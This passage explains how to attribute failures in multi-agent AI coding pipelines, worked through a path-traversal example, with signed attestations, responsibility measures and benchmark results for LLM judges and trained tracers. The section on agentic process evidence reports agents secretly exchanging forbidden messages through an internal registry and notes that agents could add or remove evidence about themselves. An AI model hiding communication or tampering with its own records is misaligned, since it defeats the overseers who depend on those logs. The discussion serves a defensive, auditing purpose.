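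### Marks on lines and snippets

A commit can contain hundreds of lines by several authors, so some developers want to record authorship line by line. Agent Trace, a draft format from January 2026, is meant to do this. Any such format needs a way to keep each record matched to the right line when the file changes. If an agent is recorded as the author of line 8 and someone then adds a line at the top, the agent's line becomes line 9.

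*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) gives each snippet of code a key that stays the same when other lines move. The keys sort by a fixed order of characters, and there is always room for another key between two existing ones. Suppose the line that joins the path has the key `V` and the line that opens the file has the key `k`. A check inserted between them would get the key `c`, which sorts between `V` and `k`, and the two old keys wouldn't change. When an agent rewrites or moves a snippet, TraceCoder keeps the old version, marks it as inactive, and links the new version to it, so an investigator can rebuild the file as it stood after any round of changes.

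TraceCoder also stores the reason for each change. Its agent writes a program, tests it, and repairs it in rounds. For every snippet that a repair changes, a database records the failed test, the error and the model's explanation. `git blame` would show only that the line had changed. In a trial on 30 small programming tasks, on average 30% of snippets had at least one such record, and a typical database was only 52 to 68 kilobytes.

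This history would have contained nothing useful about the file service. The database records which failures shaped the code, and the vulnerable line passed every test because no test checked for path traversal. No repair would have touched the line, so it would have no failure record. Alssadi and colleagues interpret a snippet without records as one that the model wrote correctly at the first attempt, which is wrong when the tests miss a flaw.

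### Signed statements about a release

The investigator also needs to know which commit was running when the data leaked. A build service usually turns a particular commit into a package, which the company installs on its servers instead of running the repository directly.

An attestation, which is a signed statement that a given process produced a given result, can record this step. The most common format comes from in-toto, a framework for checking that software went through the expected steps. An in-toto statement identifies its subject, such as a package, by name and hash. It also contains a set of claims about the subject, called the predicate, and a label for the type of claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format to describe how a build service made a package. For the file service, the statement could record that the company's build service made a package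 with a certain hash from commit 4f2a91c. The investigator hashes the package on the server, finds the statement with that hash, and reads the commit from it.

None of this shows how the commit itself came about. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a further type of statement to record that. Kainan and Hershman point out that a standard list of a program's components can show that a product contains a vulnerable library, but not which session added it. They work for JFrog, which sells a registry for storing software packages. Their paper describes a design and reports no system in operation, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

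### Agentic Process Evidence

In the proposed system, a program connected to the harness saves the log of each agent session. When the agent or a developer makes the commit, the program computes the hash of every log that contributed to it. It then signs a statement that has the commit as its subject and lists those hashes, so that a later edit to a log would show. These are the main fields, filled in for the file service:

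| Field | Content | Required for code development |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Commit 4f2a91c and its hash | Yes |
| Providers | Name and version of the harness; agent and model if known | Harness only |
| Session logs | Location and hash of the coder's log | Yes |
| Tools | Read, write | No |
| Context artifacts | Guidelines and policies given to the agent | No |
| Requirements | The employee's request | No |
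| Owner | The employee | Yes |
| Reviewers | People who reviewed the work | Only if a developer works alongside the agent |
| Result and times | Completed; start and end | Yes |

Recording the model is optional, although an investigator would need it to check whether the coder and the reviewer used the same one. When the model is recorded, the format lists the model that the harness requested separately from the exact version that responded.

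A review agent gets its own statement about the same commit, with its own log and verdict. An investigator can then trace the package on the server to its commit through the hash in the build statement, and trace the commit through the review statement to the log that contains the reviewer's instructions.

Amending or copying a commit changes its identifier, so Kainan and Hershman advise companies to create the statement only once the commit has reached the main branch. Until then, the sessions need a shared label, because the final identifier doesn't exist when the first session starts.

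The system also has a gate, a check that can stop a commit from moving on to the next stage, such as deployment. The gate confirms that an authorised program signed the statement, that the statement is about the right commit, and that every log still matches its hash. It then compares the statement's fields with the company's approval policies. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the commit. GitHub treats a skipped check as good enough to merge, so the setup has to report a failure if the gate doesn't run.

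A valid signature proves only that a particular program signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman say it doesn't prove that the statement is complete or true. If a session never reached the recording program, the statement can omit that session and still have a valid signature. If the harness recorded a false message, the signature protects it, just as a hash chain would.

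The signing key and the logs must also be out of the agents' reach, which is harder than it may seem. The paper's examples keep the logs in Artifactory, JFrog's registry. The paper also describes an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents used an Artifactory server inside the company to exchange messages they weren't supposed to share. If the file service's agents could write to the registry in the same way, they might be able to add or remove evidence about themselves.

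For code development, Kainan and Hershman define contributing sessions as the agent runs that edited the committed code. The planner of the file service edited none of it, so a company that followed this definition closely would attach the coder's log and leave out the planner's session, where the flaw began. The company could link the two within the format by naming a parent session in the coder's log or including the plan among the context artifacts. Both fields are optional, so the company would have to require at least one of them before the first release.

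## Rules for deciding which step is responsible

Suppose the company required those links, and the investigator now has the sessions of all four agents that worked on the file service. The sessions show what each agent did, but not which step to call responsible. Researchers who study failed runs have proposed several rules for choosing the responsible step, and the rules lead to different choices for the file service.

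### The earliest decisive error

Most later work follows a rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When dataset. Let *τ* be the trace of a run, with *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take the action of agent *i* at step *t* and replace it with a correct one. The steps before *t* stay as they were, and the steps after it change in response. If *τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> is the resulting run, then

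Δ<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>(*τ*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

A step with Δ = 1 is a decisive error: correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps in one run may qualify, and the rule then selects the earliest:

(*i*\*, *t*\*) = arg min *t*, over all (*i*, *t*) with Δ<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>(*τ*) = 1.

To apply this to the file service, the investigator first has to redefine failure. The service passed its tests, so if failure means failing the tests, *Z*(*τ*) = 0 and no step can be decisive. The investigator can set *Z*(*τ*) = 1 whenever the released code is incorrect or insecure.

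With that change, all four steps probably qualify, because acting correctly at any one of them would probably have prevented the flaw. For the reviewer and the tester, this assumes that the pipeline sends rejected code back to the coder. The planner is responsible under this rule only because it acted first.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts it to match the benchmark's labels, and *ReCast* (2026) notes that the other steps may still contain errors. *DCFA* (2026) defends the rule on the practical ground that the earliest step is the most useful place to make a repair. That is only partly true of the file service. Adding the third task to the plan repairs this service, but the next plan may leave out something else. A tester that always tries hostile file names would also catch the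 same mistake in later services, whatever their plans contained.

*DeFA* (2026) breaks ties differently: it checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at each step, then favors the step that most directly explains the failure. In the file service, that step would probably be the coder's, because the stranger's text passes through the line the coder wrote.

The definition also leaves unclear what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", so they assume that a complete plan leads to secure code. *ReCast* reruns the system from the corrected step, and the coder might still ignore the third task. If the corrected plan led to secure code in eight reruns out of ten, the planner's omission would be decisive only with some probability, and someone would have to decide how high a probability is enough.

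Both versions of the rule apply only to the agents' own actions. The employee's request came before the plan and didn't mention the restriction to one folder. Mentioning it might have prevented the flaw, but the request can't count as the responsible step under either version.

The three experts who labelled Who&When didn't apply the formula literally either. They spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs, or roughly 27 minutes per run. Their guidelines allowed "some subjectivity" and required them to choose the one agent they considered directly responsible, or the one that made the most serious mistake if several agents had made one. They then chose a step by that agent, but didn't re-run the systems with the step corrected. The most serious mistake need not be the earliest, so an expert following these guidelines could reasonably choose the coder of the file service, although the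 formula selects the planner. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

### The last missed chance to recover

Chen and colleagues use a different rule for TraceElephant. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable when the mistake occurs. The responsible step is then the one where that agent misses the mistake. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to detect it, so the verifier's step is responsible.

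The result for the file service therefore depends on the agents' instructions. The table assumes that the coder's only job was to carry out the plan.

| Situation | Earliest decisive error | Last missed chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer nor tester must check security | Planner | Planner |
| Only the reviewer must check security | Planner | Reviewer |
| Reviewer and tester must both check security | Planner | Tester |
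| The plan lists the path check, the coder ignores it, and only the reviewer must check completeness | Coder | Reviewer |

The reviewer fails in the same way in the second and third rows. But if the tester also has to check security, the run is still recoverable after the reviewer's approval, so adding a second checker moves responsibility away from the first.

The formal definition in the same paper selects the first step after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure, and it doesn't mention duties. Taken literally, it would select the tester in all four rows, because a tester might try a hostile file name even if nobody asked it to. The formal and informal versions agree only if "feasible" means that the remaining agents do what their instructions require and no more. The annotators' instructions used the formal wording, so some labels may depend on which version an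 annotator had in mind.

The main argument for this rule is that it respects the division of work. A company may leave security to the reviewer so that plans stay short. If it blamed the planner for every missing check, the planner would have to duplicate the reviewer's work. A better reviewer can also stop flaws from any source, including code copied from an old invoice service. Some formal work on shared responsibility also gives weight to the ability to prevent harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) models two cars that collide at a snowy junction after neither brakes. It assigns a responsibility of 0.64 to the car more likely to have been able to stop and 0.24 to the other.

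However, the rule can hide where flaws come from. Suppose the planner omits a security requirement in every run, and the reviewer misses one omission in four. The company's list of responsible steps would then contain only reviewer failures, although better plans could have prevented all of them. The company can separately count the omissions the reviewer caught, since they are recorded as rejections, if the reviewer gives its reasons and somebody reads them. Treating the planner's omissions as the reviewer's problem is still risky, because even the best reviewing models in the study by Yang and colleagues missed about a quarter of known vulnerabilities.

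The decisive-error test is about cause, while the recoverability rule is mostly about duty. A company that wants to prevent the next flaw needs the full list of decisive errors, because the easiest fix may be at any of them. The recoverability rule is better suited to judging whether an agent did its job. There is little reason to name only one step in either case. *ASCon* (2026) already treats the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

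### Degrees of responsibility

Once several steps count as causes, an investigator may want to know how much each one mattered. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a measure based on how many other things would have had to change. If an event is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this event alone. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0.

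Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was necessary, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote would not change the result. Five other voters would have to switch before any remaining vote could decide it, so *k* = 5 and each vote has a degree of 1/6.

Now take the planner and the reviewer of the file service, and assume for simplicity that either could have prevented the flaw by acting correctly. Write *P* = 1 if the planner omits the check, *R* = 1 if the reviewer misses the omission, and *L* = 1 if the released service leaks files. Then

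*L* = min(*P*, *R*),

because the leak requires both failures. Correcting either one prevents it without any other change, so *k* = 0 and both have degree 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the same result for a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match.

The result changes if there are two separate ways in. Suppose the coder omits the path check, and the tester also leaves behind a debugging page that returns any file on the machine. With *C* = 1 for the coder's mistake and *T* = 1 for the tester's,

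*L* = max(*C*, *T*).

Stopping the leak requires both repairing the path check and removing the debugging page, because the stranger can exploit either one. Each mistake makes a difference to the outcome only once the other is fixed. That is one change, so *k* = 1 and each mistake has degree of responsibility 1/2. In Halpern's version, the wood is dry, and either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire.

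In this second case, the decisive-error rule selects neither step if the rest of the run stays the same, because correcting either mistake alone still leaves a leak. Zhang and colleagues assume that everything after a correction is also done correctly. Under that assumption, the coder's step becomes decisive, but the tester's does not, because the coder's earlier mistake remains. An investigator who used that version would name the coder and could overlook the debugging page.

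In the original file service, however, the measure is little help in choosing among the agents. Each of the four could have stopped the flaw alone, so each has degree 1. The degrees also add up to 4, so they can't serve as shares of the damage. (Shapley values are designed to divide a total, which is one reason to prefer them for that purpose.)

Degree of responsibility may be more useful before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a test of fault tolerance, since a system is fragile if its success depends on one component. Suppose the coder writes the path check, and the reviewer and the tester would each have noticed if it were missing. The release then has three safeguards, each with degree 1/3, and any two could fail without causing a leak. A safeguard with degree 1 would be the only thing preventing a leak.

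Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives. One is 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls faster as the number of other changes grows. It equals the original measure when *k* is 0 or 1, so using it wouldn't affect either of the cases above. Another alternative is to give some changes more weight than others, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

### Omissions, duties and what an agent could know

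Three of the four failures in the file service are omissions, and it is hard to say which omissions count as causes. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so a simple counterfactual test counts all 100 as causes of his continued illness.

Halpern solves this by ranking situations by how normal they are and considering only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and don't treat others, so the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause and the other 99 doctors' omissions don't.

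The same reasoning applies to the reviewer. If its instructions included security, catching the flaw would have been normal, and its failure to do so has degree 1. If it was told only to compare the code with the plan, catching the flaw would have been abnormal, and the degree is 0. So even a measure of causation can depend on how the company assigned the work. Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom. By choosing what counts as normal, the modeller can rule out almost any cause.

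Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what an agent knew. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

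For the coder of the file service, suppose three situations were equally likely when it left out the path check:

- A later agent catches the omission and nothing leaks, so the coder's degree is 0.
- Nobody catches it, and there is no other way to reach the files, so the degree is 1.
- Nobody catches it, but another flaw exposes the same files, so the degree is 1/2.

The coder's degree of blame is (0 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/2. If the coder's instructions had stated that its code would go straight to release and that there was no other flaw, the degree of blame would be 1 for the same line of code.

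It isn't obvious what a language model "considers possible", so the recorded input is the nearest substitute, which is another reason to keep it. Blame can also be judged by what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's actual beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. Path traversal is at least as well documented, so by that standard a coder's failure to consider it would be a weak excuse. Neither measure is enough to determine moral responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern say also depends on intentions and the other options available.

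### How often experts disagree

The rules so far assume that people can agree on which steps were mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* with MP-Bench, a collection of 289 recorded runs from 121 configurations of agents. The agents answered research questions and did general assistant tasks. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently judged every step of every run. For each step they considered a mistake, they explained why and wrote what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

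All three experts flagged only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them flagged. Two experts flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged the other 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. That figure probably excludes the steps nobody flagged, since the shares above imply an average disagreement of about 56% on flagged steps alone. The experts would have agreed more often over whole traces, which may consist mostly of steps that everyone accepted.

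In and colleagues argue that the method should return a ranked set of steps instead of a single one. They rank each step by its consensus rate, the share of experts who flagged it. If three experts read the trace of the file service, the result might look like this, with invented votes:

| Rank | Step | Experts who flagged it | Consensus rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coder writes the path code | 3 of 3 | 100% |
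| 2 | Planner lists two tasks | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 3 | Tester tries only ordinary names | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Developers would start at the top of the list and could read the experts' reasons for each entry. The list is more useful than a single name, especially since both the planner and the tester may need repair. The researchers use the same format for language models, running them several times and combining the results. They attribute much of the models' poor accuracy on Who&When to its requirement for a single answer.

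A high consensus rate doesn't make a step more important, since it may only mean that the mistake is easy to see. If only one of the three experts specialises in security and only that expert notices a missing check, the ranking puts that step at the bottom. This matters more for silent flaws than for the visible mistakes in MP-Bench, which doesn't cover software engineering. For a vulnerability, it would be safer to check every flagged step against the known flaw before ranking them.

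### Runs with several attempts

A single label also fits poorly when agents attempt a task more than once. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had planned, failed and planned again, so each attempt had its own mistake. Five involved poor coordination between agents, and in seven the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

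In one run, the agents made four attempts to find a web page. They scrolled through a site in the first and used its calendar in the second, and each approach went wrong at a different point. During the second attempt, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues consider both agents at fault and think it would be inappropriate to name only one.

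The uncertain labels also distort tests of attribution methods. GPT-5 matched 7% of them, compared with 53% of the others, though part of this gap may exist because the uncertain runs are harder to analyse. In their own experiments, Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one true faulty step.

With released software, an investigator can at least narrow down the attempts. Suppose the reviewer rejects the first version of the file service for poor error messages, the planner and coder start again, and only the second version reaches customers. The investigator can trace the released commit to the second attempt and ignore the first, unless the agents reused the first attempt's plan or code. If the second plan was a revision of the first, the omission began in the first attempt and the planner missed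 a chance to correct it in the second.

### Missing facts or missing duties

Some of the questions behind these disagreements have factual answers. For example, the company can estimate whether the coder would have followed a third task by running the pipeline again with a corrected plan. Experts who only read a trace have to guess, so they may disagree even when a question has a factual answer.

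In other cases, the experts seem to disagree about what an agent ought to have done. In and colleagues describe a run in which one expert expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. They deliberately gave their experts no guidance on such questions, so the high disagreement may overstate how much would remain if the agents' duties were written down. Similarly, Halpern points out that two people can accept the same definition of cause and still disagree about which causal model fits the situation. He regards this as an advantage because it directs the argument to the assumptions that divide them.

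There is little evidence on how far written duties would help. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a shared rule, but agreement before discussion on which step was responsible was still only moderate. Their figures aren't comparable with those of In and colleagues, whose experts judged every step instead of choosing one. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give two groups of experts the same traces and show only one group the duties of each agent.

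Written duties would also leave some cases with more than one responsible agent. If the browsing agent in the *DoVer* example had been told to report missing controls, it would clearly have failed at its job, but the agent in charge would still have given an impossible instruction. In the file service example, a rule that each role must check security would put all four agents at fault. The investigator could list all four breaches, and would need a convention such as "earliest" or "last" only if they had to name a single agent.

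Under the recoverability rule, the reviewer of the file service is not responsible, because it was told only to check the code against the plan. Nobody was assigned to check security, and the person who decided that is not a step in the trace. If the company writes down the duties only after a leak, it can choose whichever assignment suits it best.

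## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

After the company chooses a rule, someone has to apply it to the record. This is quick for the file service, which has four steps, but some traces have more than a hundred steps, and reading those by hand is slow. Researchers have therefore tried giving the trace to a language model, which they call the judge, and asking it which agent and which step caused the failure.

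### Three ways to question the judge

Who&When tested three ways of finding the responsible step from the record. A short log of the file service can serve as an example. Along with the log, the judge learns that the released service leaks files from outside its folder.

| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Two tasks: read the file, format the response |
| 2 | Coder | Code that joins the user's text to the folder path |
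| 3 | Reviewer | "Both tasks are complete. Approved." |
| 4 | Tester | `march.txt` and `april.txt` returned correctly, all tests pass |

In the "all at once" method, the judge receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. It can compare the plan with the code, so it has a fair chance of connecting the missing task in step 1 with the vulnerable line in step 2. Long logs are harder, partly because they contain conspicuous entries that have little to do with the cause. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of about 16,000 tokens from a run that failed because an agent searched the web with a badly worded query, at step 3 and again at step 21. The judge blamed step 11, where an agent had tried to read a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

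In the "step by step" method, the judge receives step 1 and answers whether it contains the mistake. If not, the judge receives steps 1 and 2, and so on until the first yes. The judge therefore assesses the file service's plan before seeing the code. A plan with two sensible tasks looks harmless, so the judge may well pass it and stop at the coder's step. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues identify this lack of later context as the method's main weakness. A single false alarm also ends the search. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the mistake is at step 25, the search reaches that step only 29% of the time (0.95<sup>24</sup>).

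Binary search needs fewer answers. The judge reads the whole log, says which half contains the mistake, then receives only that half and repeats. Two answers are enough for a log of four steps, and six are enough for fifty. But the judge can't return to a half it has rejected. In the file service, it might choose steps 3 and 4 because a tester that tries only two ordinary names is an obvious weakness. It would then have to pick the reviewer or the tester without seeing the plan or the code. If each of six answers is right 80% of the time, all six are right in 26% of searches.

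### Scores in 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The 126 short logs come from automatically generated teams and have about nine steps each. The 58 long logs come from Magentic-One and average about 50 steps, according to Sun, Li and colleagues. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent a method identifies matches the human label, and step accuracy is the share in which the step matches.

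The original paper reported best results of 53.5% agent accuracy, using the all-at-once method, and 14.2% step accuracy, using the step-by-step method. Both figures match averages that include runs in which GPT-4o, the judge, received the correct answer to the task. The table below shows GPT-4o's scores without the answer, with Ge and colleagues' estimate for random guessing in the last row.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
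|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On short logs, a random guess found the right step more often than any of the three methods. The judge was useful mainly for naming the responsible agent, and only when it read the whole log. Giving the judge the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's step accuracy to 25.5% on short logs but lowered it to 7.0% on long ones.

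Sun, Li and colleagues improved GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the responsible step by having it read the log twice. The model first goes through the log step by step until it has three suspects in a short log or five in a long one. It then rereads the whole log with the suspects flagged. Step accuracy rose to 32.5% on short logs and 25.9% on long ones. It rose slightly further, to 33.3% and 27.8%, when the suspects came from two rules about common failures, in which an agent oversteps its role or repeats a command.

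The choice of suspects may not explain much of the gain on short logs, since flagging three steps at random gave 31.8%. Something else about the final prompt probably helped. On long logs, random suspects gave only 14.8%, so the choice mattered there. Neither rule would flag anything in the file service, where every agent kept to its role and none repeated a command.

### Scores with newer models

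Models have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer models on the same task in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, apparently with the step-by-step method. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right agent in 65% of short logs and the right step in 52%. On long logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent most often, in 82% of them, but found the right step in only 36%. The older Opus 4.8 found the right step most often, in 39% of them.

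The samples are small. The percentages correspond to 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra's 52% is 33 of the 63 short logs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 64%. Opus 5's 36% is 10 of the 28 long logs, with an interval of roughly 21% to 54%. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by one log. The labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

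*ReCast* reports lower scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the same family. In its step-by-step test, Luna scored 32% on 124 short logs and 19% on 58 long ones. The two papers used different models, different selections of logs and perhaps different prompts, so it is hard to say which of these explains the gap. An investigator who tries this should at least test the chosen model and prompt on some runs with known causes first.

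Nor is 100% a realistic target, since some of the labels are themselves in dispute.

### Information inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a wrong answer means that the model contains no information about the right step. They examined its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each step in a log, they took the activations *x* at the step's last token, put them on a common scale, and calculated a score

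*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*.

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from logs in which the responsible step is already known. The small classifier they define, called a probe, then selects the step with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change.

The probe did much better than the model's own answers. Here are the step accuracies for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model:

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
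|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Probe on activations | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Grafting | 30.2% | 10.7% |

Grafting, in the last row, is an attempt to get the information into the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the components that pass information from one part of a text to another:

1. Using labelled logs, find up to five heads that usually put most of their weight on the responsible step.
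2. Find up to five other heads that have the most influence on the step number in the model's answer.
3. On a new log, let the heads from step 1 vote for a step, and add a signal for the winner to the output of the heads from step 2.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode more about the failure than they express. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the probe was trained on labelled logs and the prompts included none. A probe can also pick up patterns unrelated to understanding the failure, such as where in a log the mistake usually occurs. According to *ReCast*, always naming the first step is right in 16% of the short logs, which beats Qwen's best prompt. The probe's 47.6% is far higher, but some of its lead over the prompts may come from learning where mistakes usually occur.

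Grafting was less reliable. It found the responsible step in three of the 28 long logs, compared with two for the best prompt, but it identified the right agent in 32% of them, compared with 64% for that prompt. Both techniques also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. In the short logs, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step more often with a prompt than Qwen's probe did.

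### Models trained to trace failures

Another approach is to train a model specifically to find the responsible step, but labelled runs are scarce because labelling them by hand takes so long. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automatically produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems that worked on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

The labels came from both failed and successful runs. For a failed run, a model that knew the correct solution proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the system ran again from there. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. For a successful run, a model corrupted one step, and if the run then failed, that step became the label. A re-run can succeed by luck, so some labels on failed runs may mark a step before the responsible one.

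The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. If *t*\* is the labelled step and *t* the model's answer, the reward was

*R* = ½ exp(−(*t* − *t*\*)² / 2) + ½ *a*,

where *a* is 1 for the right agent and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing. Naming the right agent but the step next to the correct one gives about 0.80, so the model gets credit for coming close.

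Training raised the model's step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on short logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on long ones, in tests that didn't give it the correct answer to the task. The paper's headline result is a lead of about 18 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than the trained model on short logs (38.8%) and got one fewer of the 58 long logs right. A small model that roughly matches Claude Sonnet 4 is still useful to a company that wants to keep its traces on its own machines.

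In one of the paper's examples, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales and gave the wrong answer. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to an error message from the code at step 6. The trained model traced it to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence appeared only at step 11.

In the coding runs, which matter most for a software pipeline, the trained model identified the right agent 72% of the time but the right step only 19% of the time. In the mathematics runs, it identified the right step 58% of the time. If a coder takes thirty steps, a reviewer who knows only that the coder was at fault still has to read most of the log.

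*ReCast* combines training with the idea behind the probe. It runs the trace through an unmodified model, Qwen3.5-27B, and averages the model's activations over each step. It keeps only the layers that best separated responsible steps from others in the training data, and measures how far each step is from the average step in successful runs. A small network then takes the whole sequence as input and scores every step. The training data were 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs.

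Its step accuracy on Who&When was 45.4% for short logs and 33.3% for long ones, 5.7 and 9.2 points above the next best method in the comparison. It can also produce a shortlist of steps. On the 85 Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, it ranked the labelled step first in 36% and in the top five in 78%. An investigator with a long trace may find five steps to check more useful than a single answer that is usually wrong.

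Scores were much higher when the training and test runs came from the same collection. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a failure. After training on part of its text runs, *ReCast* found the responsible step in 91% of the rest. Those runs are easier, since a random guess is right 26% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 64% without special training. Inserted failures may also stand out more than natural ones. Still, the result suggests that a company with many labelled failures from its own pipeline could do better than the Who&When scores imply. It would first have to find and label those failures, which is hard for silent flaws because it hasn't noticed them.

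### Comparing repeated runs

Programmers had a statistical method for finding bugs long before language models. They run many tests, note which parts of the program each test uses, and suspect the parts that appear often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Ge and colleagues adapted this method to agents in a system called FAMAS, which reruns the whole task 20 times. A language model then sorts the steps from all the logs into a common list of actions, so that two differently worded searches for the same thing count as one action.

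The basic measure of suspicion is an older formula named Kulczynski2. For a given action,

*K* = ½ ( *n<sub>cf</sub>* / (*n<sub>cf</sub>* + *n<sub>uf</sub>*) + *n<sub>cf</sub>* / (*n<sub>cf</sub>* + *n<sub>cs</sub>*) ),

where *n<sub>cf</sub>* is the number of failed runs that contain the action, *n<sub>uf</sub>* the number of failed runs without it, and *n<sub>cs</sub>* the number of successful runs that contain it. The first fraction is the share of failures that include the action, and the second is the share of runs with the action that failed.

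Suppose the company runs the file service's pipeline 20 more times, and 12 of the 21 services turn out to be vulnerable. With invented counts:

| Action | Vulnerable runs (of 12) | Secure runs (of 9) | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder joins the path without a check | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Planner lists only two tasks | 11 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Tester tries only ordinary names | 12 | 8 | 0.80 |

The coder ranks first almost by definition, because a service is vulnerable exactly when it lacks a working check. The formula therefore identifies the vulnerable line, which the investigator could already find with `git blame`. The planner's entry is more informative. Three of the 14 incomplete plans still led to a secure service, so the omission mattered but didn't guarantee a vulnerability.

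FAMAS multiplies this measure by three other factors:

*S* = α · *K*<sub>λ</sub> · (1 + β) · (1 + γ).

Here β is the action's share of everything that agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears. *K*<sub>λ</sub> is the same formula, except that a run counts for less if it repeats the action many times. The factor α depends on *f*, the number of times the action occurs in the failed run under investigation:

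α = 1 + log<sub>1/λ</sub> *f*, with λ = 0.9.

An action that occurs once has α = 1, and one that occurs twice has α = 7.6. The other factors together can't exceed 4, so repetition strongly influences the ranking. This weighting suits the long logs in Who&When, where agents often retry a bad approach. Compared with Kulczynski2 alone, the full formula raised step accuracy from 24.1% to 41.4% on long logs, but only from 19.8% to 23.8% on short ones. The formula is a poor fit for the file service, where the planner left out the check once and no agent had a reason to try again.

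The method is also slow, averaging about 105 minutes per failure, and someone has to check whether each new run succeeded. That is easy when the failure is a wrong answer, but checking for a vulnerability means attacking 20 more services. If all 20 had the same flaw, perhaps because the agents share a model, *K* would be 1 for every action that occurred in all 20 runs, and the basic formula couldn't distinguish the planner from the coder.

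### Special methods against a plain prompt

The table compares step accuracy on Who&When when the method doesn't receive the correct answer.

| Method | Model | Short logs | Long logs | Needs besides the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three original methods | GPT-4o | 16.6% | 8.8% | Nothing |
| Suspects first (Sun, Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 27.8% | Rules about common failures |
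| Trained tracer (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% | Labelled runs |
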